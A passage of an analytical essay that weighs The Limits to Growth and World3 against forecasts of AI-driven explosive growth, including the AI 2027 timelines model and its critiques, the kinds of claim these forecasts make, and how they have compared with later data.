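| 1 | 50% | 3.74 |
| 2 | 17% | 1.24 |
| 3 | 7% | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.03 |

The sum starts far above the line and drops below it once the AI workforce has grown about 2.2-fold. With a σ of 0.6, it drops below the line after 16- to 17-fold growth. In either case, the explosion ends unless machines keep taking over more tasks. The 13% threshold alone is therefore of little use for an economy whose weak links strongly limit output.

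Whether a test counts as parametric or structural depends partly on how the equations are written. Lowering σ changes a parameter, but the short form of the condition doesn't contain σ. Similarly, leaving technical progress out of a model is the same as setting its rate to zero. It is more useful to ask whether the tests varied the assumption that decides the result. Ord's change from continuous feedback to feedback in steps is also a structural test, and it removes the singularity.

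### Software on the edge

The idea that AI could speed up its own software research with no help from the rest of the economy has the narrowest margin, because the estimated β for software, about 1, is right on the dividing line. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself, compared with 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips.

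Forethought's odds of 65% are lower than the equation implies, since a hardware β of 0.2 puts chip research at five times the threshold for an explosion. The essay relies on mathematical work by two of the four economists who later published the explosion condition. Its lower odds presumably allow for the chance that the estimate of β, or the equation itself, is wrong.

Automating 5% of the work in the other sectors widens the margin, and growth then explodes as long as β for software is below about 1.48. If β for hardware is 1 instead of 0.2, the limit drops to about 1.14. The six-year singularity that Davidson and colleagues simulate assumes full software automation and 5% automation elsewhere, so it depends on β for hardware more than its description suggests.

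Whether β is slightly above or slightly below 1 matters less in the short run than in the long run. If AI does all software research on a fixed supply of chips, then by the time software is ten times better, progress is 26% faster than at the start if β is 0.9, and 21% slower if β is 1.1. Only after a thousandfold improvement is progress twice as fast as at the start in the first case and half as fast in the second. When β is near 1, the next few years therefore depend much more on how fast progress starts than on whether growth counts as explosive.

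The same is true of the threshold in Nordhaus's growth model. Nordhaus described societies decaying to extinction when technical progress is slightly below the threshold and growing richer indefinitely when it is slightly above. With progress of 0.2% a year, just under his threshold of 0.25%, living standards would take about 1,100 years to halve.

### Hammond's objection

Samuel Hammond, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation in 2023, thought that forecasts of explosive growth were a trivial result of such knife-edges. He was criticizing the AK model, a simple growth model in which output is proportional to capital, so the exponent on capital, α, is exactly 1. If α is slightly lower, each new machine adds less output than the last and growth dies away, and if it is slightly higher, output goes to infinity. When AI can do all human work, extra AI systems count as capital, so α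 jumps to about 1, and any gain from research then sends output to infinity.

Erdil and Besiroglu anticipated this. In their version, research also raises output, and they use an estimate from Bloom and colleagues' data that doing 1% more research eventually improves technology by 0.32%. Growth then explodes if α and 0.32 add up to more than 1, which means α must exceed 0.68. So growth could still explode if the inputs that people cannot build more of, such as land, earned less than 32% of income.

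If land and natural resources earn 20% of income, as in Nordhaus's example, growth explodes for any β below 5. Bloom and colleagues' figure is about 3.1, well below that threshold, and dividing 1 by 3.1 gives the 0.32. But Hammond doubts that 0.32 would hold if a huge number of AI researchers were added, and expects it to fall towards zero without a major breakthrough. Nobody has data on research at that scale, so the margin is wide only if the historical trend continues.

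He also questions the form of the equation. A pizzeria that gets better at making pizza and reinvests its profits will eventually run out of people who want more pizza. Its customers will turn to hamburgers, and not everything it learned about pizza will help make hamburgers. Some newer growth models therefore spread research over a growing number of products. If products multiply as fast as researchers do, the effort on each one stays the same, so a larger economy no longer innovates faster and the feedback from output to ideas that drives explosive growth is missing. This seems less of a problem for AI research, because a better AI system could work on both pizzas and hamburgers.

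Hammond's other alternative comes from the economist Thomas Philippon, who finds that American total factor productivity has risen by a roughly constant amount each year, not a constant percentage, with one change of pace around 1930. If AI raised that yearly amount to 30% of today's productivity level, productivity would grow 30% in the first year, 23% in the second and 7.5% in the eleventh.

| Year | Technology at the start of the year | Growth during the year |
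|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 30% |
| 2 | 1.3 | 23% |
| 6 | 2.5 | 12% |
| 11 | 4.0 | 7.5% |

Hammond expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, before it settles down again. Philippon's pattern comes from a century in which people did the research, so it can't rule out a change when machines take over that work. But it shows that equations predicting quite different futures can fit the same history.

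### The AI 2027 timelines model

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story about the arrival of superhuman AI. It drew on a model of when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineers can, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the model's two methods started from METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete, and extended the trend until the tasks were long enough to indicate a superhuman coder. It repeated the calculation many times with randomly drawn input values to produce a range of dates.

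The central choice was how the time needed to double task length would change. In 45% of the simulations, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, the one after that about 3.6, and infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. In 10% of the simulations each doubling took longer than the one before, and in the rest they all took equal time. The model also allowed for AI speeding up AI research.

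A recalculation without that speed-up shows how much the result depends on the 10%. It starts from 15-minute tasks and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months, with a target of ten working years (20,000 hours).

| Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Months until tasks of ten working years | Months until tasks of infinite length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 28 | 30 |
| 0.90 | 37 | 45 |
| 0.92 | 42 | 56 |
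| 0.95 | 51 | 90 |
| 1.00 | 73 | Never |
| 1.05 | 109 | Never |

The date when the horizon becomes infinite is extremely sensitive to the assumed value. The date when it reaches a very long but finite length is less sensitive, though the time until then still doubles as the value rises from 0.90 to 1.00.

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model, arguing that the past data barely constrained the curve. Two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, fitted METR's measurements about equally well. One became infinite before 2030, and by then the other had reached tasks of only a few months. Titotal also noticed that the date of the infinite horizon depends on the first doubling time and the 10%, but not on how long a task AI systems can do today, so starting from nanoseconds instead of minutes would not change the date.

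In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project forecasters agreed that many curves fit the data. They said that someone who assumes a much shorter task length today should also assume a longer doubling time, which shifts the whole curve to the right. That is reasonable, but the doubling time then has to come from the data, and they were unsure of that too. They raised their estimate from 4.5 months to about 5.5 or 6.

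They defended the accelerating curve on conceptual grounds and now think it deserved a probability above 45%. METR measures a task by how long it takes people. An AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon by definition, and a curve that reaches infinity with finite effort has to bend upwards at some point. They also argue that long tasks all draw on the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so a system that can do a one-year project is already close to doing a two-year one.

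If AI systems come to beat people at tasks of every length, the first argument shows that the curve must bend. It doesn't show that the bend has started, or that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the forecasters, described estimating the number by asking himself how much harder various jumps in task length feel. Comparing jumps measured in hours with jumps measured in weeks implied that each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last. Comparing weeks with years implied 0.7. For the successor model, the group chose a central value of 0.92, partly because 0.7 fitted the past badly. In the table above, moving from 0.92 to 0.93 or 0.90 changes the results far less than moving to 1, which would mean no speed-up. The case against 1 rests almost entirely on the conceptual argument.

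Titotal also ran the model backwards. This is a fairer test than the one on World3, because the trend is a formula for task length at each date and does not magnify small errors in reverse. The model matched the past poorly, and the test exposed a bug. The forecasters had assumed that AI already made research about 1.1 times as fast and, in Lifland's estimate, would make it 8.5 times as fast by the time of the superhuman coder. They joined the two values with a curve that fell below 1 when extended into the past, which implied that AI had been slowing researchers down a few years earlier. Fixing the bug moved the middle forecast back by nine months and made the accelerating curve fit the past much better. The AI Futures Project called that good fit lucky, since nobody had checked it before publication.

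The corrections, including some from another critic, Peter Johnson, together moved Lifland's middle forecast from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The random draws had not covered this kind of error, because every draw went through the same faulty code. Corrections can also make a forecast earlier. According to the AI Futures Project, fixing some badly wrong numbers in an earlier model by Davidson moved its middle date for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030.

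## Prediction, scenario or warning: what the modellers claimed

The AI 2027 forecasters had given a date, so when they corrected their model, anyone could see that their middle forecast had moved by more than two years. Many claims made with World3 and the AI growth models are harder to check. A dated prediction names an event and a deadline, such as "this bridge will close by 2040." A conditional adds an "if", as in "the bridge will close by 2040 if nobody repairs it." A pattern claim describes how something tends to behave, often without a date, as in "neglected bridges decay slowly for decades and then fail quickly." A warning is usually a conditional whose author hopes the condition won't be met.

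### The claims in the 1972 book

Meadows and colleagues made several kinds of claim. Their population projections are conditional. If Mexico's birth rate fell gradually to replacement level by 2000, they wrote, its population would still grow from 50 million to 130 million by 2060. Their main conclusion, that the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, is also conditional, on present trends continuing. They also made a claim about the world system's general pattern, that its "basic behavior mode" is exponential growth followed by collapse.

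The modellers explained the pattern claim by comparing it to throwing a ball straight up. Anyone can predict that the ball will rise, slow down and fall, but predicting how high it will go and when it will land takes precise information about the ball, the wind and the throw. They wanted to know how the world economy behaves near its limits, not how many people would be alive in 1993. They described this as prediction only "in the most limited sense of the word", wrote that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction", and said that the exact timing of events in the standard run was not meaningful.

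In the same paragraph as the remark about timing, however, they wrote that without major changes "population and industrial growth will certainly stop within the next century". Near the end of the book they left out the condition and said they suspected growth could not continue for another hundred years. Both statements imply that growth would end by about 2072.

The comparison with a ball is also less helpful than it seems. People know from experience that a thrown ball falls, but nobody has watched a world economy collapse. Even a ball would never come back if it were thrown faster than about 11 kilometres a second, ignoring air resistance. The rate of technical progress plays a similar role in World3, since the Sussex group postponed the collapse indefinitely by adding steady progress throughout the model.

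Technological progress also makes the condition "if present trends continue" ambiguous. For the standard run, Meadows and colleagues assumed the world system would keep working as it had for the previous hundred years. Technology improved throughout those years, but in World3 most of it stays the same unless the modellers change a number. The condition could therefore mean that technology keeps improving or that it largely stops improving, and the model's outcome depends on which.

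Forrester made a stronger claim for his own model, World2. He wrote that he had more confidence in it than in any other model available to him, and that it was therefore "the model I should use for recommending actions", as Hecox quotes him. He invited anyone with a better model to set it out in the same detail. He acknowledged that he had not allowed for how people's values might change once they recognised the danger. According to American Scientist, he advised a congressional committee in the 1970s to curtail investment in industry and food production to slow population growth. That advice depends on less investment leading to fewer births or more deaths, and a model can produce curves of the right shape while getting that effect wrong. In *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, a RAND Corporation paper, Allen (1975) concluded that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated the case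 for their model as a policy tool.

### When "it was not a prediction" is a fair reply

Defenders of *The Limits to Growth* often reply that it was never a prediction. The reply is fair when critics hold the authors to the exact date or height of a peak, which the authors had said they could not give. Some critics would be wrong even if the standard run were a prediction. Ben Purvis, a researcher who works with system dynamics, cites Ugo Bardi's view that criticism peaked in the 1990s, when critics said the predicted collapse had failed to happen. But in the standard run, growth continues into the 21st century.

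The reply is less fair when defenders use it to protect the model from almost any outcome. If growth continues past the expected peak, they can say the timing was never meaningful. If better technology explains the growth, they can say present trends did not continue. If neither defence works, they can say the collapse may still come.

Modellers can make a long-range scenario testable early by stating in advance what should happen along the way. In World3, resource depletion eventually raises the share of industrial capital that goes to obtaining resources. If that share stayed flat in the real world while industry grew for decades, that would be evidence against the standard run long before 2072.

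The disclaimers about timing also weaken the book's advice. Meadows and colleagues found that their stabilising policies worked in their model if they started in 1975 and failed if they started in 2000. The Club of Rome's commentary, printed at the end of the book, called for a significant change of direction within the decade. The model's general pattern is enough to support starting sooner, because a growing economy uses up more resources every year. But the claim that 2000 would be too late depends on dates that Meadows and colleagues had said were not meaningful.

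### A book without its equations

The launch of *The Limits to Growth* made its disclaimers easy to miss. Forrester's book on World2 had reached few people, although Hecox judges the two books to be essentially the same in structure and conclusions. For *The Limits to Growth*, a new organisation, Potomac Associates, hired an editor and an illustrator to rework Donella Meadows's draft, and a public relations firm to promote it. On March 2, 1972, Dennis Meadows presented the findings to about 250 invited guests at a symposium that Xerox paid for at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington.

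According to Hecox, very few early reactions came from a careful reading of the book; most reviewers relied on the publicity and the symposium. The economist Wilfred Beckerman called the report "a brazen, impudent piece of nonsense", according to Purvis, and several Columbia University economists summed it up in the *New York Times* as garbage in, garbage out.

Most people who wanted to check the equations had to wait more than two and a half years for the technical report, though the modellers gave drafts to a few groups of critics, including the one at Sussex. Hecox found no public explanation for the delay, which left the modellers open to the charge that they were revising the model to head off criticism. He still thought the publicity might have been worth the damage to their reputation, because it drew attention to long-term problems.

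Meadows and colleagues published early because governments make decisions every day using some model, even if it exists only in an official's head. This is a good reason to publish an imperfect model, but it is also a reason to publish the equations, since the team listed openness to inspection among the main advantages of a formal model.

### Could the warning have worked?

The Club of Rome's commentary described the study as a warning, not futurology. A defender can therefore argue that if no collapse comes, people must have listened. If engineers warn that a dam will burst and the owners repair it, the engineers were not wrong. But the dam also stays intact after a false alarm, so the defender has to show that people took the recommended steps, that they did so because of the warning, and that those steps prevented the collapse.

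The world did not follow the book's main recommendation. The stabilised run held population constant from 1975 and industrial capital constant from 1990, but in reality both kept growing. In 1976 Hecox wrote that no significant effort had gone into studying long-term problems, let alone designing solutions.

It is easier to argue that the book influenced narrower changes, such as smaller families and cleaner industry, but both had begun before it appeared. The economist Mahbub ul Haq, whom Hecox quotes, pointed out in 1972 that fertility was already falling in 56 of the 66 countries with accurate data. Meadows and colleagues mentioned an American proposal to spend $105 billion on reducing pollution by 1975. The book may have sped these changes up. To find out, one could compare countries whose governments took it seriously with similar countries whose governments did not.

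Defenders cannot claim both that people heeded the warning and that the world has followed the standard run. A comparison by Graham Turner, mentioned in American Scientist, found a close match between the model and data for 1970 to 2000. The standard run assumes that people do not change course, so the better it fits those decades, the less effect the warning can have had in them.

### What the AI modellers claim

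The same distinctions apply to the AI forecasts. (The classification in the table is an inference, not the forecasters' own.)

| Claim | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues: growth explodes if the feedbacks add up to more than 1 | Conditional | Steady growth in an economy above the threshold |
| Jones and Tonetti: if machines keep improving at their historical pace, income in 2060 is 13% above trend | Conditional | A much larger or smaller gain at that pace |
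| GATE: growth becomes explosive well before machines can do every task | Pattern | Machines doing most tasks with little extra growth |
| Bayesian Investor: growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 | Dated prediction | Slower growth in 2040 |
| AI 2027 forecast, as revised: a 30% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 | Dated prediction with a probability | Poor scores over many such forecasts |

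Davidson and colleagues' threshold is a mathematical result, true of any economy that fits their equations, but the real economy may not fit them. In their model, the singularity comes six years after full automation of software research, and they don't predict when that automation will happen. A reader who expects it in 2030 would put the singularity in 2036.

Some definitions make a claim impossible to check. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defines an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time, which nobody could observe. It also defines self-sustaining acceleration as progress that speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power. A company could in principle test for that by keeping its staff and chips constant for a while and checking whether its progress still speeds up.

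Jones and Tonetti call their simulations "inherently speculative" and mark their numbers as preliminary. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their appearance in a Princeton webinar series, also says they simulated the model to "speculate". In their abstract, they state more firmly that the acceleration is "remarkably slow". They describe earlier work, including GATE and the model by Davidson and colleagues, as highlighting "theoretical possibilities", and say theirs differs because it uses measurements of past automation. Those measurements make the condition "if history continues" more precise, but they are not evidence that it will.

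Each of Jones and Tonetti's calibrations describes what would happen if its assumptions held, but Jones and Tonetti also expect the real economy to fall between the two, which is a prediction. It implies far slower growth in 2040 than Bayesian Investor expects, so at least one of these forecasts will have proved wrong by then.

GATE has the same problem as World3's standard run. Potlogea and Ho say they built it for qualitative insight, but its default scenario had growth of 23% in 2027, and people tend to read a default as the modellers' best guess.

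AI 2027 combines a story with a forecast, and the two should be judged differently. A story is easier to imagine than a probability, but every added detail makes it less likely to come true as written. If ten steps each have a 90% chance, given the steps before them, the whole sequence has a chance of about 35%. The forecast can be scored against what happens. The original version gave a 45% chance that no superhuman coder would exist at the end of 2027, and the revised version gave 70%. If none exists by then, the result would favour the revision by about 1.6 to 1. That is weak evidence, and it would take dozens of such forecasts to show who forecasts well.

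*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* is a warning. Its first recommendation is to find out how far companies have automated AI research. These measurements would also help people tell later whether a warning had been heeded or had been a false alarm. Forecasts of explosive growth may help to cause it rather than prevent it, since investors who believe them will pay for more chips.

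### What a claim needs before it guides policy

*Groping in the Dark* (Meadows, Richardson and Bruckmann, 1982), published a decade after *The Limits to Growth*, reports on a conference at which the builders of seven global models reviewed their own work. Some teams had built their models to refute others. The title comes from a story about a man who loses his key inside his house but searches outside, where there is more light. A global modeller tells the story to a colleague from a more rigorous field with better data, and says that he himself is groping in the dark. The story is a good defence of studying badly measured problems, but it gives no reason to trust the answers.

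The modellers agreed that nobody should expect precise predictions from computer models of social systems, but that inexact understanding can be useful. They could not agree on how far ahead a model can project or how to test one. They did agree that modellers should test their models much more than they usually did, checking them against the real world, for sensitivity to uncertain inputs, and over the full range of possible policies.

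Predictions, scenarios and warnings need different tests. The best evidence for a dated prediction is a record of earlier forecasts made by the same method, with probabilities attached. The World3 modellers had no such record, and AI forecasters have only a few years of one.

*Groping in the Dark* concluded that current trends were unlikely to continue, so a model run that assumes they will is a poor guide to what will happen. Such a run is more useful for comparing policies, but then the model must be right about what each policy does. Forrester and a student wrote that the final purpose of testing a model is to give other people enough confidence in it to change policy. *American Scientist* judged in 2012 that World3 had not yet given people that confidence. AI growth models face the same test when someone uses them to recommend a tax on automation or a limit on computing power.

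A pattern claim has to hold when the equations change as well as when the numbers do. World3 does not collapse if technical progress continues, and AI does not produce explosive growth when σ is low unless automation keeps advancing quickly. A pattern that passes only some of these tests can still justify cheap measures. Spending 1% of output is worthwhile if it has more than a 2% chance of preventing the loss of half of all output. Stopping growth costs far more. If incomes would otherwise have grown by 2% a year, holding them constant for 50 years leaves them 63% lower than they would have been. It would take much stronger evidence to justify stopping growth than to justify asking AI companies how much of their research they have automated.

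At their conference, the global modellers also agreed that the documentation should let any other team run a model and reproduce every published result. *The Limits to Growth* did not meet that standard until 1974. The AI 2027 forecasters did better, since within about two months of publication, titotal had run their model and found a bug in it.

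## How the forecasts have fared

World3 is one of the few global models old enough to be checked against what has happened since it was built. Several researchers have made the comparison, and most report that World3 did well.

### Thirty years of data

Graham Turner, a researcher at Australia's national science agency, made the first systematic check. In *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (2008), he compared world data for 1970 to 2000 with three World3 runs: the standard run, the stabilised run, and a run that applies only technological solutions to every problem. He scaled most of the data to equal World3's output in 1970, so he was testing how well each run matched the changes over the next thirty years. For each variable, he allowed an error of up to 20% in the value in 2000 and up to 50% in its rate of change.

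| Variable | Real-world measure | The standard run in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | UN estimates | Close, but only because errors in births and deaths cancel out |
| Food per person | Calories supplied | About 5% off |
| Industrial output per person | UN index of production | Within 15% |
| Services per person | Electricity use and literacy | Close to electricity, well above literacy |
| Pollution | Carbon dioxide in the air | About 15% too high |
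| Resources remaining | Fossil and nuclear fuels | About 5% below the lowest estimate |

The other two runs did worse. The stabilised run underestimated population by about 25%, and the technology run put services per person 35% above the level indicated by electricity data and 80% above the level indicated by literacy data. Turner concluded that the world was following the standard run.

That conclusion is weakest for resources and pollution, the two variables that end growth in World3. Nobody knows how much fuel the earth originally held, so Turner used a low and a high estimate, which left between 76% and 91% of it in the ground in 2000. That range is wide enough to fit all three runs about equally well. For pollution, he counted only the carbon dioxide above 300 parts per million, roughly the level in 1900, because World3 starts that year with no pollution. By this measure, pollution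 rose 2.7-fold from 1970 to 2000, against a little over threefold in the standard run. Measured from the pre-industrial level of 280 parts per million, it only doubled, which makes the standard run more than 50% too high.

The failure of the other two runs is also less informative than it looks. Both assume that in 1975 the world cut pollution per unit of output to a quarter and made birth control available to everyone. This didn't happen, so the real world was bound to differ from those runs, whether or not a collapse was coming.

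### Why a fit before the peak proves little

All of World3's published runs were still growing in 2000, as Turner points out. Forecasts of collapse and of endless growth can therefore both match the data up to that year. Much simpler forecasts would also have passed his 20% test. World population was 3.7 billion in 1970 and 6.2 billion in 2000. Extending the growth rate of about 2% a year overestimates the 2000 figure by 8%, and extending the 1960s trend in a straight line underestimates it by 8%. Food supply per person rose by roughly 15%, so even a forecast of no change would have been close enough in value.

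Turner argues that World3's parts interact so much that a serious flaw in one would have spread to the others and spoiled the fit. This is right for the parts that were active between 1970 and 2000. But by 2000 the standard run had not reached the steep part of the resource table, which causes the collapse, so a large error there would not have affected the fit.

Turner (2014), in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, extended the comparison to 2010 and tried to test that table directly. He reasoned that the share of capital used to obtain energy should be about the same as the share of energy used to obtain energy, which is 5% to 10% in studies of oil. World3 has 10% when half the resources remain, and Turner took about half of conventional oil to be gone, so he counted this as confirmation. However, World3 also has 5% when nearly all the resources remain, so the same evidence also fits a world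 that has barely started using them. This test covers only conventional oil, while his resource comparison counts all fuels.

Turner also used the fit to answer Vermeulen and de Jongh, who had averted World3's population collapse with three changes of 10%. When he repeated their experiment, industrial output per person stayed level for decades and then fell, so the changes had only delayed the collapse. The long plateau supports his reading of World3. It also shows that two versions of the model can have the same history up to 1975 and differ widely afterward.

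In his 2014 paper, Turner thought the early stages of collapse could come within a decade or might have begun already. In the standard run, industrial output per person starts to fall steeply around 2015, the death rate rises from about 2020, and population shrinks from about 2030. Turner suspected that expensive oil had contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, but his industrial data ended in 2007. By UN figures, manufacturing output per person was about a sixth higher in 2023 than in 2015. The world's death rate jumped in 2020 and 2021 because of Covid-19, but by 2023 it was close to its earlier level.

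### Four scenarios and a tie

Branderhorst (2020) repeated the exercise in her Harvard master's thesis, *Update to Limits to Growth*, using data up to 2019 and World3-03, the 2004 version of the model. She published the results in a journal the following year under the same title and the name Gaya Herrington. She compared ten variables with four runs and expected the standard run to fit best. Counting ties, the technology run was the closest fit for seven variables, the run with doubled resources for six, the standard run for four and the stabilised run for three.

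Branderhorst acknowledges that little separates the four runs. They diverge significantly only after 2020, and for pollution and resources they were still practically identical. The technology run was the best match for human welfare because its rate of change was 42% off, within her 50% limit, while two others were off by 66% and 70%. She notes that one more year of data could reverse such a result.

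Her figures are less favourable to World3 than the counts are. Most values were within 20% of the data, but many rates of change were far off. At her last data point, food per person was already falling in all four runs, while the real supply was rising. Death rates were rising in the runs but not in reality, and the ecological footprint was growing three to ten times as fast in the runs as in reality. Levels change slowly, so a model can stay close to them for years after it gets the direction of change wrong, including at a turning point, where the direction changes first.

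The period of real forecasting was also shorter than it seems, because the authors revised the model in 1992 and again for the 2004 edition. In *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), a summary for the Club of Rome, Herrington called the fit a testament to World3's accuracy. She expected economic growth to halt within two decades and left open whether a collapse would follow. In a later text for Earth4All, a Club of Rome initiative, she announced an update with 2022 data but still described the fit as close "for now".

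### The dated claims of 1992

The turning points forecast in *Beyond the Limits* (1992) were early enough to check. In the baseline run that Nordhaus examined, food per person peaks in 1994 and falls by 40% over the next three decades. The UN's food agency, FAO, calculates that the world's food supply rose from 2,825 calories per person a day in 2010 to 3,016 in 2023. A 40% fall from even the 2010 figure would leave about 1,700, less than most adults need. According to UK government statistics, production also grew faster than population during the pandemic, with output per person rising by 3.8% for meat and 0.5% for cereals between 2019 and 2022.

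These figures are averages of what farms and shops supply, including food that people throw away. Hundreds of millions of people still go hungry. But World3's food variable is also a world average, so the comparison is fair.

In the same run, industrial output per person peaks around 2010 and then falls by about 4% a year, which would have left it about 40% below the peak by 2023. Manufacturing figures show that actual output per person kept rising. The run's population peak, around 2035, is still to come.

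The Limits to Growth books did not claim to predict exact dates, so a peak that arrived ten years late would not count for much against them. But food per person moved in the opposite direction from the forecast for three decades. Anyone who still expects the predicted pattern has to explain what was wrong with the model in 1992. The usual answer is that the stock of resources was larger than the model assumed, and the latest revisions examine this.

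### Recalibrating the model

Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) tested World3 another way in *Understanding Global Systems Today*, by adjusting its numbers until it matched data from 1995 to 2012. They found that people had invested more in reducing pollution, and had made farming and services more productive, than World3's run with doubled resources assumed. They said that accurate data on physical limits do not exist, so they did not assess whether an overshoot was coming.

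According to Guliyeva and colleagues, *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2024) adjusted 35 of the model's parameters to best fit eight sets of data. The largest changes were to the lifetime of industrial capital, the delay before pollution does harm, and the time needed to develop land for cities and industry. The recalibrated model still overshoots and collapses in the coming decade, with higher peaks that arrive a few years later. Guliyeva and colleagues say the peaks arrive fifty years later, which disagrees with Nebel and colleagues' summary. Resilience's *Limits to Growth was right about collapse* (2025) quotes Nebel and colleagues as dating the collapse to between 2024 and 2030, with resource depletion as the cause.

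Part of that window has passed. In *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, Warm (2026) ran the model with the recalibrated numbers and found that industrial output should have slumped in 2025 or earlier. It had not. Warm, who thinks the world is close to its limits, suspected that the pandemic had distorted the data for 2020 to 2022. He then changed only the initial stock of fossil fuels until the model's industrial output matched the world's production of motor vehicles. The best match was 1.55 trillion tonnes instead of 1.3 trillion, and this 19% increase moved the industrial peak from the recent past to about the present.

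Warm tried to check the new figure by extrapolating from the decline in production's growth rate, a standard method in the oil industry, and got about 1.8 trillion tonnes. He concedes that vehicle production so far could fit any of the three stocks he tried, and he expects the years 2026 to 2028 to show which is right. Cars are also a doubtful stand-in for industry as a whole, because people may buy fewer of them for reasons unrelated to fuel.

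The table gathers the peak dates, mostly from Warm's own list.

| Run | Peak of industrial output |
|---|---|
| Standard run, 1972 | About 2010 |
| Reference run, 1974 | About 2018 |
| Baseline of *Beyond the Limits*, 1992 | About 2010 (per person) |
| Standard run of the 2004 version | About 2020 |
| Nebel and colleagues' recalibration | About 2023 |
| Warm's recalibration, 2026 | About 2025 |

Since 2004 the forecast peak has moved later with each revision and has stayed close to the present. This would happen if the world were nearing a real limit and modellers were locating it more precisely, but it would also happen if no limit were near, because every refit to an economy that is still growing has to put the peak later. The only way to tell which is true is to leave one version's numbers unchanged for a decade and compare its forecast with what happens.

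### Infinite population by November 2026

The opposite kind of forecast has a longer record. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal *Science*. They argued that people, unlike most animals, cooperate, so a larger population is better at overcoming natural limits and grows faster. They fitted this equation to 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years:

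population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

In the equation, the population roughly doubles whenever the time left until late 2026 halves, and it reaches infinity on the date in the title, give or take five and a half years. The paper was partly a joke, but its equation did fit the population data. The table compares the equation with later UN estimates.

| Year | Population, equation (billions) | Population, actual (billions) | Growth rate, equation | Growth rate, actual |
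|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | 53% | 0.9% |

Until the 1990s the population was larger than the equation predicted, so the equation might have looked too cautious. In 1990, thirty years after publication, it would have passed both of Turner's tests. But it had failed long before then, because population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and then fell, while the equation required it to keep rising. The error took about three decades to become obvious in the size of the population. On 13 November 2026 there were about 8.3 billion people.

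The forecast failed because the demographic transition ended the pattern in which rising output led to faster population growth. Von Foerster and his co-authors could not have predicted this from two thousand years of population figures.

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer used population estimates reaching back a million years. He found that for most of history, each extra billion people went with about half a percentage point of extra annual population growth. At today's population, that relationship would give growth of over 4% a year, about five times the actual rate. Kremer therefore built falling birth rates at high incomes into his model. He also had evidence for the feedback between population and technology that did not depend on fitting a curve. Rising seas separated the continents at the end of the last ice age, and by 1500 the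 more populous regions had more advanced technology, with Eurasia and Africa first, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fitted a similar curve to world output and added random shocks, which produced a range of possible dates for output to become infinite, with a median of 2047. If the economy were on a hyperbola ending in 2047 and at least as steep as von Foerster's, it would be growing by about 5% this year and 10% in 2037, but it is growing by about 3%. Roodman's shocks allow for slow decades, so the current rate doesn't refute the model. Unless growth picks up soon, though, the projected date will move later, much as World3's peak has.

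Supporters of explosive growth forecasts can fairly reply that AI might restore the feedback loop. Population figures can't test that claim, so the evidence has to come from AI.

### The short record of the AI forecasts

World output has not accelerated. Most of the AI growth models don't predict an acceleration yet, because their explosive growth begins only after far more automation than exists today. The exception is GATE's default scenario, which projects 23% growth next year.

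In the United States, where companies have invested most in AI, output grew by between 2% and 3% a year from 2023 to 2025. Output per hour worked grew by a little over 2% a year, compared with about 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres has so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%, because most of the money goes on imported equipment. Including the effect of the stock market boom, the gain is about 0.6%. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large". Nordhaus's earlier tests for an approaching singularity also found little sign of one.

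These figures favor the forecasters of small effects, but their forecasts deserve the same scrutiny. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect about 20% of the work people do, that companies would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of that within ten years, and that doing so would cut the cost of each task by about 14%. Multiplying the three gives a gain in total factor productivity of about 0.7% over the decade. The total can't be checked until 2034, but the inputs already look dated. The estimate of cost savings comes from experiments with the chatbots of 2022 and 2023, which helped people with short pieces of writing or code, whereas AI systems now complete software tasks that take people many hours. Yet doubling both the share worth automating and the saving per task gives a gain of only 2.6% over ten years. Even if Acemoglu badly underestimated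 AI's abilities, his method could still rule out explosive growth, because it includes no feedback from higher output to research.

*AI 2027* made predictions precise enough to check. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote it, reported that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace during 2025, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. For example, the scenario had the best AI system solving 85% of a standard set of software problems by the middle of 2025, and the real figure was about 75%. The scenario has a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, that would take about 35 months, until March 2028. This is a self-assessment covering only one year, but few forecasters of any kind have published such a comparison.

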